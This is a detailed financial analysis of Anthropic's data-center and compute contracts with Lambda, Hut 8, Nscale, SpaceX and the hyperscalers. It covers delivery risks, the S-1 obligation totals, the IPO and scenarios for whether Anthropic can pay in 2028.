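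Large AI clusters can also disturb the grid's voltage. Thousands of chips may start or pause a calculation together, so a site's demand can change by many megawatts within seconds. Hut 8 plans to smooth out these changes with batteries, which could make approval easier but would also need to be installed and tested.

Transformers are a common cause of delay because large ones can take two years or more to arrive. Cooling is another, since these chips can't run until the liquid cooling works, even if the hall has power. Hut 8's early purchases reduce the risk of transformer delays more than the risk of cooling delays, because cooling depends heavily on installation and testing.

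Chip supply is probably a smaller problem. Anthropic's 350 megawatts are about 3% of the 12.1 gigawatts of Rubin equipment that Bernstein expects Nvidia to ship in 2027. Nvidia also has a strong reason to supply Lambda on time, because Nvidia will reportedly owe rent on the building even if the chips are late.

Lambda's finances are a bigger concern. Even if Hut 8 delivers the first hall on time, Anthropic will have no computing power to use there if Lambda still lacks a lease and a loan for the chips.

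### Water, taxes and local opposition

Hut 8's promise to use no municipal water applies to cooling. KRIS 6 News reports that restrooms, sinks and other basic needs will use about 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day in each phase, roughly as much as a small restaurant uses. Water for the cooling system will come from outside Nueces County and last four to seven years, so Hut 8 may have to replace it once during Anthropic's six-year contract.

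Gonzales expects the wastewater to go to the nearby O.N. Stevens Water Treatment Plant. That plant produces drinking water, so sewage would normally go elsewhere. His broader question about where Hut 8 will dispose of the old cooling water is still reasonable. He also believes many supporters underestimate how much noise and light neighbours will have to live with.

The project has influential local supporters. Hut 8's statement on the audit included praise from the county sheriff, the superintendent of the Calallen school district and the president of Del Mar College. Texas counties also have little power to restrict land use, which makes it harder for opponents to stop a project that is already under construction.

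Political pressure can still stop a project at an earlier stage. In July, a company called Diode withdrew its proposed data center in Henderson County after deciding that the project did not meet the governor's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). Withdrawing would cost Hut 8 far more, because it has signed the two leases and borrowed $4.25 billion for the first building.

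Taxes are more likely to change the project's cost than its opening date. It is unclear whether Nueces County has granted Beacon Point a property tax reduction. The leases are triple-net, so a reduction would mainly benefit Nvidia, or Lambda if Nvidia passes the tax on. KRIS 6 News puts the investment at about $8.5 billion per phase, with 945 construction jobs and 115 permanent ones. That is about $74 million per permanent job, which opponents of tax breaks could cite against the project.

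The state's sales tax exemption for data centers could matter more to Lambda. The exemption's cost to Texas has grown from an estimated $14.6 million in the 2014–2015 budget period to a projected $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Abbott wants the legislature to repeal some data center tax exemptions in its next session, which starts in January 2027. If Lambda was counting on the exemption and lost it, the 6.25% state tax on $12 billion of equipment would come to $750 million.

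### How a delay would show

Companies often reveal a delay by making a date vaguer, for example by changing "first quarter" to "first half". Hut 8's annual report, due in early 2027, will be worth checking for such changes. Several events during the year should also show whether the project is on time.

| Expected date | Event | What a delay would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | Beacon Point receives power | Trouble with the grid work or ERCOT's approval |
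| April to June 2027 | Hut 8 opens its first hall at River Bend | Construction problems that could also affect Beacon Point |
| First half of 2027 | Hut 8 finances the second building | A later start for the second phase |
| First half of 2027 | Lambda signs a lease and borrows for chips | A finished hall with no computers |
| July to September 2027 | Hut 8 delivers the first hall at Beacon Point | Later rent for Hut 8 and, if Anthropic is using this building, later computing |

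The dates for the two financing events are estimates. Lambda is private and may not announce its lease, but Anthropic now has public shareholders and would probably have to disclose the cancellation of such a large contract.

If the first hall were delayed past November 2027, the Hut 8 subsidiary that owns the first building would have to make a third interest payment to noteholders before it had collected any rent.

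## Adding the deal to Anthropic's other computing contracts

Lambda is one of Anthropic's smaller suppliers. Anthropic has promised more than three times as much to each of Google and Amazon, and its deals with SpaceX could be worth about as much as the one with Google. On 10 November Anthropic put all its purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $34.9 billion for Lambda would be a little under 4% of that.

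### The contracts Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three hyperscalers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the amended S-1 that Anthropic owes Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", a payment that covers any shortfall. If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of computing from Amazon over the ten-year contract, it would owe Amazon the other $20 billion.

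Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and it can leave the Amazon contract if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's original commitment to Microsoft in November 2025 was $30 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so the minimum has risen by half in a year.

The SpaceX contract is much easier to leave. Under the terms that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Anthropic could therefore leave after paying about $3.75 billion more. SpaceX could also take back the computing capacity with the same notice, for example if it wanted the chips for its own AI models.

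By October, further deals had raised the SpaceX total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It is unclear whether the later deals have the same notice period.

Less is known about the smaller contracts. CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal in a press release but left it out of its regulatory filings, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The deal's reported value of $6.8 billion is therefore less well supported than the hyperscalers' minimums. The newsletter also counts a 20-year lease from TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that moved into AI, among Anthropic's obligations.

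*Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists a $50 billion contract with Fluidstack and a contract worth about $10 billion with Volta, a startup that was a week old when Anthropic signed with it.

The table below covers only signed contracts. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the capacity figures for Amazon and for Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) gives the exit terms for Nscale.

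| Supplier | Signed | Value | Period | Capacity | Chips | When Anthropic can leave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Unknown | Nvidia | If Microsoft breaches the contract or has not delivered a block | Sean |
| Google | March 2026 | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Unknown | Google TPU | Unknown | Sean |
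| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | Undisclosed | 2027 to 2031 | About 3.5 GW | Google TPU | Unknown | InterCapital |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Amazon Trainium | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it | Sean, InterCapital |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Unknown | Nvidia | With 90 days' notice, at least for the May deal | Forlini, Bloomberg Law |
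| CoreWeave | By July 2026 | $6.8 billion | Several years | Unknown | Nvidia | Unknown | capefearadvisors |
| TeraWulf | By July 2026 | Unknown | 20 years | About 401 MW | Unknown | Unknown | capefearadvisors |
| Fluidstack | By August 2026 | $50 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stanciuc |
| Volta | By August 2026 | About $10 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stanciuc |
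| Nscale | August 2026 | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | About 460 MW | Nvidia | If Nscale lacks financing or opens late | Stanciuc, Eastmoney |
| Lambda | August 2026 | $34.9 billion | Six years | About 350 MW | Nvidia | Now, because Lambda missed a lease deadline | Patience |

Lambda's contract ranks seventh of the nine with a known value.

### A second Nscale deal and an unnamed tenant

Nscale and Anthropic have also discussed a second contract worth about $45 billion, Reuters reported on 19 October in a story quoted by Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). The deal would cover another 460 megawatts on the same campus in West Virginia. Anthropic would also get a right of first refusal on a third building, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026). Nscale would have to offer Anthropic that building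 before other customers.

Anthropic and Nscale had probably not signed a second contract by 12 November. The value of Nscale's active and signed contracts rose by only $2.4 billion between the end of August and that date, from $103.4 billion to $105.8 billion, and a second Anthropic contract would have added far more.

The table omits the $7.2 billion, 18-year lease that an unnamed AI developer signed with Hut 8 on 1 December. The developer could be Anthropic, but OpenAI and several others also fit Hut 8's description. Anthropic develops frontier models, has started leasing data centers more directly, and is already a partner at Hut 8's River Bend campus. The TeraWulf lease also suggests that Anthropic is willing to sign for around 20 years with a former bitcoin miner.

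Anthropic's accounts may not resolve the question, because the lease would add only 0.8% to the company's obligations and Anthropic could include it in a total without naming the landlord.

### Nscale's contract, the closest match to Lambda's

Nscale's contract is the best guide to what Lambda's may contain, because the two deals are similar and Nscale has had to describe its own to investors. The first reports of Nscale's contract, on 26 August, relied on anonymous sources. Aker, a Norwegian shareholder in Nscale, then confirmed a contract of about $45 billion in a regulatory announcement but did not name the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

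Nscale named Anthropic on 18 September, when it filed its own S-1 for a New York listing. It valued the agreements at "up to" $44.6 billion and disclosed that nobody had yet committed to finance them (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*).

The computing is to come from the first of three buildings at Monarch, a 2,250-acre campus in West Virginia that Nscale is developing with American Intelligence & Power Corporation. The finished campus would have about 1.35 gigawatts and its own power plant, so Nscale does not depend on a grid operator as Hut 8 does in Texas. But Nscale has to build the plant, and Radar Digital, citing the Financial Times, reports unresolved problems with permits and money.

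Eastmoney gives a larger figure, up to two gigawatts by the first half of 2028. Both figures could be right if 1.35 gigawatts is the IT capacity and two gigawatts includes cooling and losses. Their ratio, 68%, is close to Beacon Point's 70%. If 1.35 gigawatts is the IT capacity, Anthropic's 460 megawatts, about a third of it, would also be IT capacity, and the comparison with Lambda's price per megawatt would be valid.

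The planning documents put the cost of the campus and power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. That is about $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, or $12.2 billion for 350 megawatts, which supports the earlier estimate of $12 billion for Lambda's equipment.

Before Anthropic, Microsoft planned to use the site. It signed a letter of intent in March but left in the summer. The letter was non-binding, so Microsoft paid no penalty, and it gave no public reason for leaving, according to Forkast. Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* reports that both companies had discussed the capacity that Anthropic later bought. Microsoft may therefore have still wanted the site but lost it to Anthropic.

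Nscale needs at least $30 billion of debt and equity to build Anthropic's data center. Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reports revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Nscale's debt grew from $78.9 million to $5.5 billion over the same period. Anthropic's contract would bring in about $7.4 billion a year, which is about 18 times Nscale's annualized revenue for those nine months. The equivalent ratio for Lambda is less than four.

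Nscale also has little experience operating at this scale. At the end of August, it had only 25,000 GPUs in service out of the 461,000 it was running or had promised to customers. Its active contracts were worth $2.6 billion, or 2.5% of the contract total it reported.

Nscale hoped to raise part of the money by listing its shares in 2026, but has postponed the listing, probably until the first quarter of 2027. Eastmoney reports that Nscale's managers wanted a valuation above $30 billion, while investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. At the investors' valuation, Nscale would have to raise more for one customer's data center than the company is worth. Lenders could still provide most of the money, since they would rely more on Anthropic's payments and the chips than on Nscale's value.

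In November, Nscale dropped an earlier statement that it had enough money for at least 12 months and told investors that it would need more in 2027. It has also slowed hiring. Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or get the project running on time.

| | Nscale | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per year | Up to $7.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Chips | Vera Rubin | Nvidia, probably Vera Rubin |
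| Builder | Nscale and a partner | Hut 8 |
| Power | Its own plant | The Texas grid |
| Money still needed | At least $30 billion, for the building and chips | Perhaps $12 billion, for the chips |
| First computing | Late 2027 | September 2027 to October 2028 |

Lambda's project is easier to finance than Nscale's. Hut 8 has already borrowed for the first building in Texas, and Nvidia has reportedly promised the rent, whereas Nscale has to find the money for nearly everything. But when Anthropic's six years ended, Nscale would have a share in a building and a power plant, while Lambda would have old chips and possibly nine more years of rent to pay.

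Lambda's position is worse than Nscale's in one respect, because Anthropic can reportedly already cancel its contract with Lambda but can leave Nscale only if certain failures occur.

### Why the contract values cannot be added up

The nine known values in the table add up to $543 billion, which is not a meaningful total. It combines minimum and maximum amounts, covers very different periods and probably counts some computing twice. It also leaves out large commitments.

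The Microsoft and Nscale contracts have similar dollar figures but represent different commitments. Anthropic has to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion if Microsoft delivers, while it will pay Nscale at most $44.6 billion and perhaps nothing.

Dividing a contract's minimum spending by its maximum capacity gives an unrealistically low price. For Amazon, dividing $110 billion by five gigawatts and ten years gives $2.2 million per megawatt per year, about an eighth of Lambda's price. Anthropic would almost certainly pay Amazon far more than the minimum if it used all five gigawatts.

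The contracts run for different lengths, so they compare differently by year than by total. Amazon's minimum is 3.2 times the value of Lambda's contract, but only 1.9 times as much per year. The SpaceX deals are large and short, so their yearly cost is high. If Anthropic used all $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, it would pay SpaceX about $33 billion a year, close to the roughly $34 billion at which Sean puts the combined yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

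Some commitments overlap because they pay for the same computing at different stages. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrowed money to buy Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the borrowing at roughly $36 billion in June and named New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as the reported locations. According to capefearadvisors, Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

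The debt, Broadcom's guarantee and Anthropic's lease payments all relate to the same chips. If the Louisiana chips are for River Bend, Hut 8's $7 billion lease to Fluidstack covers the building that would house them, and Fluidstack's $50 billion contract with Anthropic may cover both the chips and the building. Adding all these figures together could therefore count the same computing three or four times. The Texas deal carries the same risk.

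Google appears twice in the table for a similar reason. Its agreement with Broadcom and Anthropic covers 2027 to 2031, within the period of the $121.3 billion contract, and the sources do not separate the two. Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, and the Broadcom agreement may be part of that.

The largest known missing commitment is Anthropic Direct, a program under which Anthropic leases data centers through partners instead of buying computing power from a cloud company. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

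### What the totals in the S-1 include

Anthropic's own total avoids most of the double counting because it includes only what Anthropic has to pay, not the rent Lambda pays a landlord or the debts of a chip-leasing company. But the total has changed with each version of the filing.

When the S-1 became public on 26 October, Forlini put Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion of contracts plus the later TPU computing. She describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but also reports that it covers several providers and terms of one to 20 years, so it is almost certainly the sum of many contracts.

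A week later, the amended filing gave $895.4 billion, and the next amendment gave $900.9 billion. Forlini's figure is probably lower because it leaves out some groups of obligations, such as the Anthropic Direct leases, which she reports separately. Anthropic is very unlikely to have signed more than $300 billion of contracts in that first week.

The $900.9 billion seems to exclude the later TPU computing, since Sean reports that Anthropic leaves that computing out of its table of obligations. Including it would raise the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

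AdValorem found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total comes from contracts that depend on conditions or that Anthropic has a right to terminate, which leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments. If the Lambda and Nscale deals are both in the conditional group, they make up 37% of it.

The payments extend over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the costs by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. If Lambda delivers its first computing capacity in late 2027, about half of the $34.9 billion Lambda contract will fall in each period.

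### Why Anthropic buys from so many companies

The simplest reason for using several suppliers is that no single one can provide enough computing soon enough. Available power limits the computing at each site, and the hyperscalers are short of capacity too. Semafor reports that Google's executives have described supply constraints and a plan to put frontier AI development first. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to Sean.

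The hyperscalers are also Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from the computing it orders. All three have invested in Anthropic and use its models, so they have something to lose by treating it badly. But Anthropic would have little protection if one of them decided it needed the chips more for its own models.

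Lambda has less reason than SpaceX to withdraw computing capacity from Anthropic, because it has no frontier model of its own and closed its chat assistant in 2025. SpaceX develops competing AI models and can leave the May agreement at short notice. Adding suppliers reduces the risk of such a withdrawal only if the new suppliers' interests differ from those of the existing ones.

Anthropic also spreads its work across four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's GPUs. Each family needs its own low-level software, so engineers have to adapt and test the models for each one. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to chips, and it says in the S-1 that this took "years of significant investment".

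Using several kinds of chips lets Anthropic choose whichever are cheapest or available, and helps it negotiate. Amazon knows that Anthropic could place its next large order with Google, and Nvidia knows that both companies offer an alternative. A developer whose models ran only on Nvidia's chips would not have this leverage.

Besides adding engineering work, splitting orders can mean smaller discounts, and Anthropic cannot easily combine chips in Texas, West Virginia and Tennessee for one training run. Anthropic also has to rely on some very young or weakly financed companies. Amazon can pay for a data center from its own cash, while Nscale, Lambda and Volta probably need a signed contract with Anthropic before anyone will lend them the money.

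Anthropic Direct is meant to address some of these problems. Anthropic's partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing it needs. If this works, Anthropic could keep some of the profit that now goes to companies like Lambda, but it would also take on more of the risk that buildings stand empty or chips lose value. Anthropic would also still depend on its rivals. Forlini lists up to $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

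### How far the new suppliers all depend on Nvidia

Lambda, Nscale, CoreWeave and SpaceX all rent out Nvidia's chips, so buying from all four gives Anthropic little protection against a problem with Nvidia.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in May, after the first SpaceX deal, that custom chips were not close to replacing Nvidia's for the biggest projects. It pointed out that Anthropic had chosen Nvidia's chips for its largest new order even though it already relied on Amazon and Google, the two companies with the strongest alternatives. IDC also noted that Anthropic had chosen SpaceX over neoclouds such as Lambda. Anthropic has since bought from Lambda and Nscale too, which strengthens IDC's point about Nvidia.

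But IDC exaggerates if it means that Anthropic has no real alternative. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon total $231 billion. Its contracts that use Nvidia's chips, including Microsoft's, total about $252 billion, counting SpaceX and Nscale at their maximum values. Even though this comparison favors Nvidia, nearly half the money goes to computing that mainly uses other chips. The later TPU purchases would push Nvidia's share well below half.

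The dependence matters more for some problems than for others.

| Problem | Contracts most exposed |
|---|---|
| The Texas grid connection is late | Lambda |
| The power plant in West Virginia is late | Nscale |
| Google keeps more TPUs for its own models | Google, and Google and Broadcom |
| Nvidia ships Vera Rubin late | Nscale, and probably Lambda |
| Nvidia stops supporting neoclouds | Nscale and Lambda |
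| Lenders lose confidence in AI | Nscale, Lambda and other young suppliers |

Having several suppliers helps with the first three problems, because a late power plant in West Virginia does not affect sites in Texas. It helps much less with the others. Nvidia provided $2 billion of the more than $3 billion that Nscale raised in September through convertible financing, which investors can exchange for shares. But Nvidia has no obligation to give Nscale priority for chips or a better price. Nvidia also reportedly holds the lease on the building that Lambda needs.

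Nvidia's support for such companies became less certain on 12 November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Dina cites a report in The Information that investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals and that projects at Nscale depend on Nvidia continuing to invest. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply the same month, which makes it harder for similar companies to raise money.

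Lambda and Nscale could therefore fail to deliver at the same time for the same reason. Anthropic would not have to pay for computing it never received, but it would lose about 810 megawatts it expected from late 2027 onward. The best replacement would probably come from Amazon or Google, since their chips do not depend on Nvidia and Amazon's contract allows for up to five gigawatts. Using either would increase Anthropic's dependence on competitors, which it had tried to reduce.

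## Testing whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic could easily pay Lambda out of its current revenue. The contract would cost an average of $5.8 billion a year, and Anthropic was taking in $67.8 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. Even the mistaken $45 billion figure would come to only $7.5 billion a year. It is less certain that Anthropic can pay Lambda and all its other suppliers at once, since it owes them about a year's revenue in the next 12 months alone.

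### How short of computing Anthropic is

Anthropic's spending is the best evidence that it needs more computing. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing, nearly as much as its entire computing bill for the second quarter, which Forlini puts at $5.6 billion. At that rate it would spend $20 billion a year on short-term computing, more than three times what it would pay Lambda annually.

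Much of the demand comes from existing customers using Claude more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% on 30 September, according to Rijo, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous 12 months.

Anthropic has also rationed Claude. In August 2025 it introduced weekly limits for paying subscribers after some had run its coding tool almost continuously. Outages are weaker evidence of a shortage because software faults cause many of them. In September 2025, Anthropic also blamed three bugs for several weeks of poor answers and denied that it lowered quality when demand was high.

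Anthropic warns in its S-1 that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that it is bidding against some of the world's largest technology companies. Google and Microsoft, for example, had both discussed the West Virginia capacity that Anthropic later bought from Nscale. This competition helps explain why Anthropic signed with Lambda before Lambda had secured a building.

However, part of the shortage is Anthropic's choice. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That was about a quarter of its computing spending, and most of the rest went on developing new models. Anthropic could serve more customers by training less, but its models might then fall behind.

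Growth has also slowed, with revenue rising 47% in the third quarter after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames users' dislike of several Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI. If he is right, a lack of chips was not the main reason growth slowed that quarter. Even if Anthropic is short of computing in 2026, it may not need the Texas computing in 2031.

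### Revenue, costs and the payments due

Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter, according to figures Rijo takes from the amended S-1. The nine-month total is $33.24 billion, which matches the reported $33.2 billion. The third-quarter figures are unaudited.

The first-quarter figures below are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter.

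| 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Computing cost roughly $9.0 billion in the first half, or about 55% of revenue, and $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48%. Kahn reports first-half spending of $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure and $2.4 billion on serving customers, a total of $12.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the full $12.1 billion were for computing, computing would have cost $6.5 billion in the first quarter, more than all of Anthropic's operating expenses in that quarter.

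The third-quarter operating loss makes the underlying business look worse than it is because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. That margin was 19% in the second quarter, and Anthropic attributes most of the decline to short-term computing.

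Anthropic's net losses are far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, but they are a poor measure of its ability to pay. Most of the loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the shares promised to these investors became worth more, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

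Anthropic must pay suppliers $70.7 billion in cash in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes. That is 104% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its average yearly payment to Lambda is 8.6% of that revenue, though Lambda will probably send most of its bills after those 12 months.

The payments then get larger. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves $380.9 billion for the following three and a quarter years:

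$380.9 billion / 3.25 = about $117 billion a year

The total obligations exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This is probably an updated figure for the extra Google chips that Anthropic plans to use between 2028 and 2031. Spread over those four years, the payments would add about $40 billion a year.

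### The share sale

Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then raised the price to $83. It sold 1.1 billion shares to the public for $91.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the amount Anthropic raised to $117.6 billion. The widely reported total of $119.5 billion also includes shares that existing owners sold.

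Google had already promised to invest part of its share of the $26.0 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). All seven buyers also supply computing, chips or chip parts, so the charge of circular financing applies here too. However, $26.0 billion is less than 3% of Anthropic's total obligations.

The share sale gave Anthropic a way to pay for computing without borrowing more. It already had $6.2 billion of debt, which it calls "substantial" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the money "positions us really well" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

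Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed 17% above the offer price. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, just below the offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

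These swings do not affect the money Anthropic has already raised, but they would change how many new shares it had to issue to raise more. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so raising another $50 billion would mean issuing new shares equal to about 3% of the company. At half that price, the figure would be nearly 7%.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on 30 September, including an undrawn credit line. Adding the share sale brings the total to about $264 billion before fees, more than seven times the value of the Lambda contract.

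Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is already profitable and has spent little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. This is good evidence that Anthropic has managed its money well so far. But most of the large computing contracts had not yet started, so its past cash flow is a poor guide to 2028.

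### Two scenarios for 2028

In the first scenario, Anthropic's revenue doubles from its annualized third-quarter level by 2027 and grows another 50% in 2028. That would be a sharp slowdown from the past year, when revenue grew more than tenfold. In the second scenario, revenue stays at its third-quarter level.

Both scenarios use the $117 billion average for committed payments. Anthropic's costs other than computing were about $5.0 billion in the second quarter, or $20 billion a year, which is 30% of annualized third-quarter revenue. The table applies that percentage to both scenarios.

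| 2028 | Revenue grows | Revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $203 billion | $68 billion |
| Committed payments | $117 billion | $117 billion |
| Other costs | $61 billion | $20 billion |
| Left over | $25 billion | −$70 billion |
| Lambda's share of revenue | 3% | 9% |

If its revenue grows, Anthropic can pay everyone it has already signed with. The $25 billion left over would not cover the extra $40 billion a year for Google's chips, but Anthropic could pay the remaining $15 billion from its cash.

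If revenue stalls, Anthropic would lose $70 billion in 2028 but still have around $15 billion left at the end of 2030. It starts with $264 billion and would use about $23 billion in the year to September 2027, then $70 billion a year. If it also had to pay for the extra Google chips, the money would run out in early 2030.

A fall in revenue would be more dangerous. If revenue halved immediately and other costs stayed at $20 billion, Anthropic would run out of money in about October 2029, roughly two years into the Lambda contract.

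These estimates assume that Anthropic can draw its whole credit line and that payments are spread evenly from late 2027 onward. Payments will more likely start lower and rise as new data centers open, which would make them easier to cover in 2028 and harder in 2030.

Some of Anthropic's financing could also shrink if its growth stalled. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest on the Broadcom notes, which help pay the rent on chips, is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. This saves Anthropic cash early on, but every $1 billion borrowed would grow to $1.54 billion after five years.

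### What Anthropic could do if revenue stalled

Anthropic's quickest option would be to leave contracts with short notice periods or other exit rights.

| Contract | Possible saving in 2028 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $15 billion to $33 billion | The 90-day notice period may cover only the May deal |
| Nscale | Up to $7.4 billion | Anthropic can leave only if Nscale lacks financing or opens late |
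| Lambda | $5.8 billion | The right to cancel may no longer exist by then |

Together, these would save $28 billion to $46 billion, or 40% to 66% of the shortfall. Leaving SpaceX would save far more than leaving Lambda.

The full values of these three contracts total $200.0 billion, so they may make up nearly all of the $213.8 billion that AdValorem counts as conditional or open to termination. If so, few of Anthropic's other contracts are easy to exit.

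Anthropic's right to leave Lambda is most useful now, before Lambda borrows for the chips. By 2028, with the chips installed and working, Anthropic would probably have to pay or negotiate.

Lambda could accept a price cut of up to 35% and still pay its lenders, according to the earlier estimate of its costs. It might prefer that to a dispute with the customer that accounts for 70% of its backlog. Lambda and Anthropic could also agree to a longer contract at a lower yearly price, since Nvidia owes rent on the building for nine years after Anthropic's six-year contract ends.

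Anthropic could also resell the computing capacity, if the contract allows it. If it charged half the price it pays Lambda, it would recover $2.9 billion a year. The price it could get would depend on why its revenue had stalled. If customers had moved to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more computing capacity and might pay well for it. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, many companies would be trying to sell spare capacity at the same time.

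Training fewer models would save less than it seems, because Anthropic would still owe its take-or-pay suppliers for the chips it no longer needed for research. It could use those chips to replace short-term computing, which it can stop buying fairly quickly.

### The mismatch with customers, and Amodei's reply

Kahn's objection to these contracts is that Anthropic has committed itself to suppliers for years, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage. The company warns investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

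At the end of June 2026, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That equals only about eight weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and 15% of what Anthropic owes suppliers in the year from September. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap between customers' commitments and its own by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

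The 900% retention figure is evidence that customers find Claude useful, since nothing forced most of them to spend more. But a customer that increased its use ninefold in a year without a long contract can cut it quickly, especially if a rival's model is cheaper. Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models had already reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

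Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered this kind of criticism at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. He said Anthropic has to arrange computing years before it knows what its revenue will be. It would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little, and might not have the revenue to pay for it if it arranged too much. So it plans around a pessimistic forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

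The rule is sensible, but it depends on an accurate forecast. If Anthropic is too optimistic about the whole range of outcomes, the outcome it puts at the 10th percentile could really be at the 30th. Anthropic has signed nearly all the contracts described here since Amodei made the remark, and it may have applied the rule less strictly to them.

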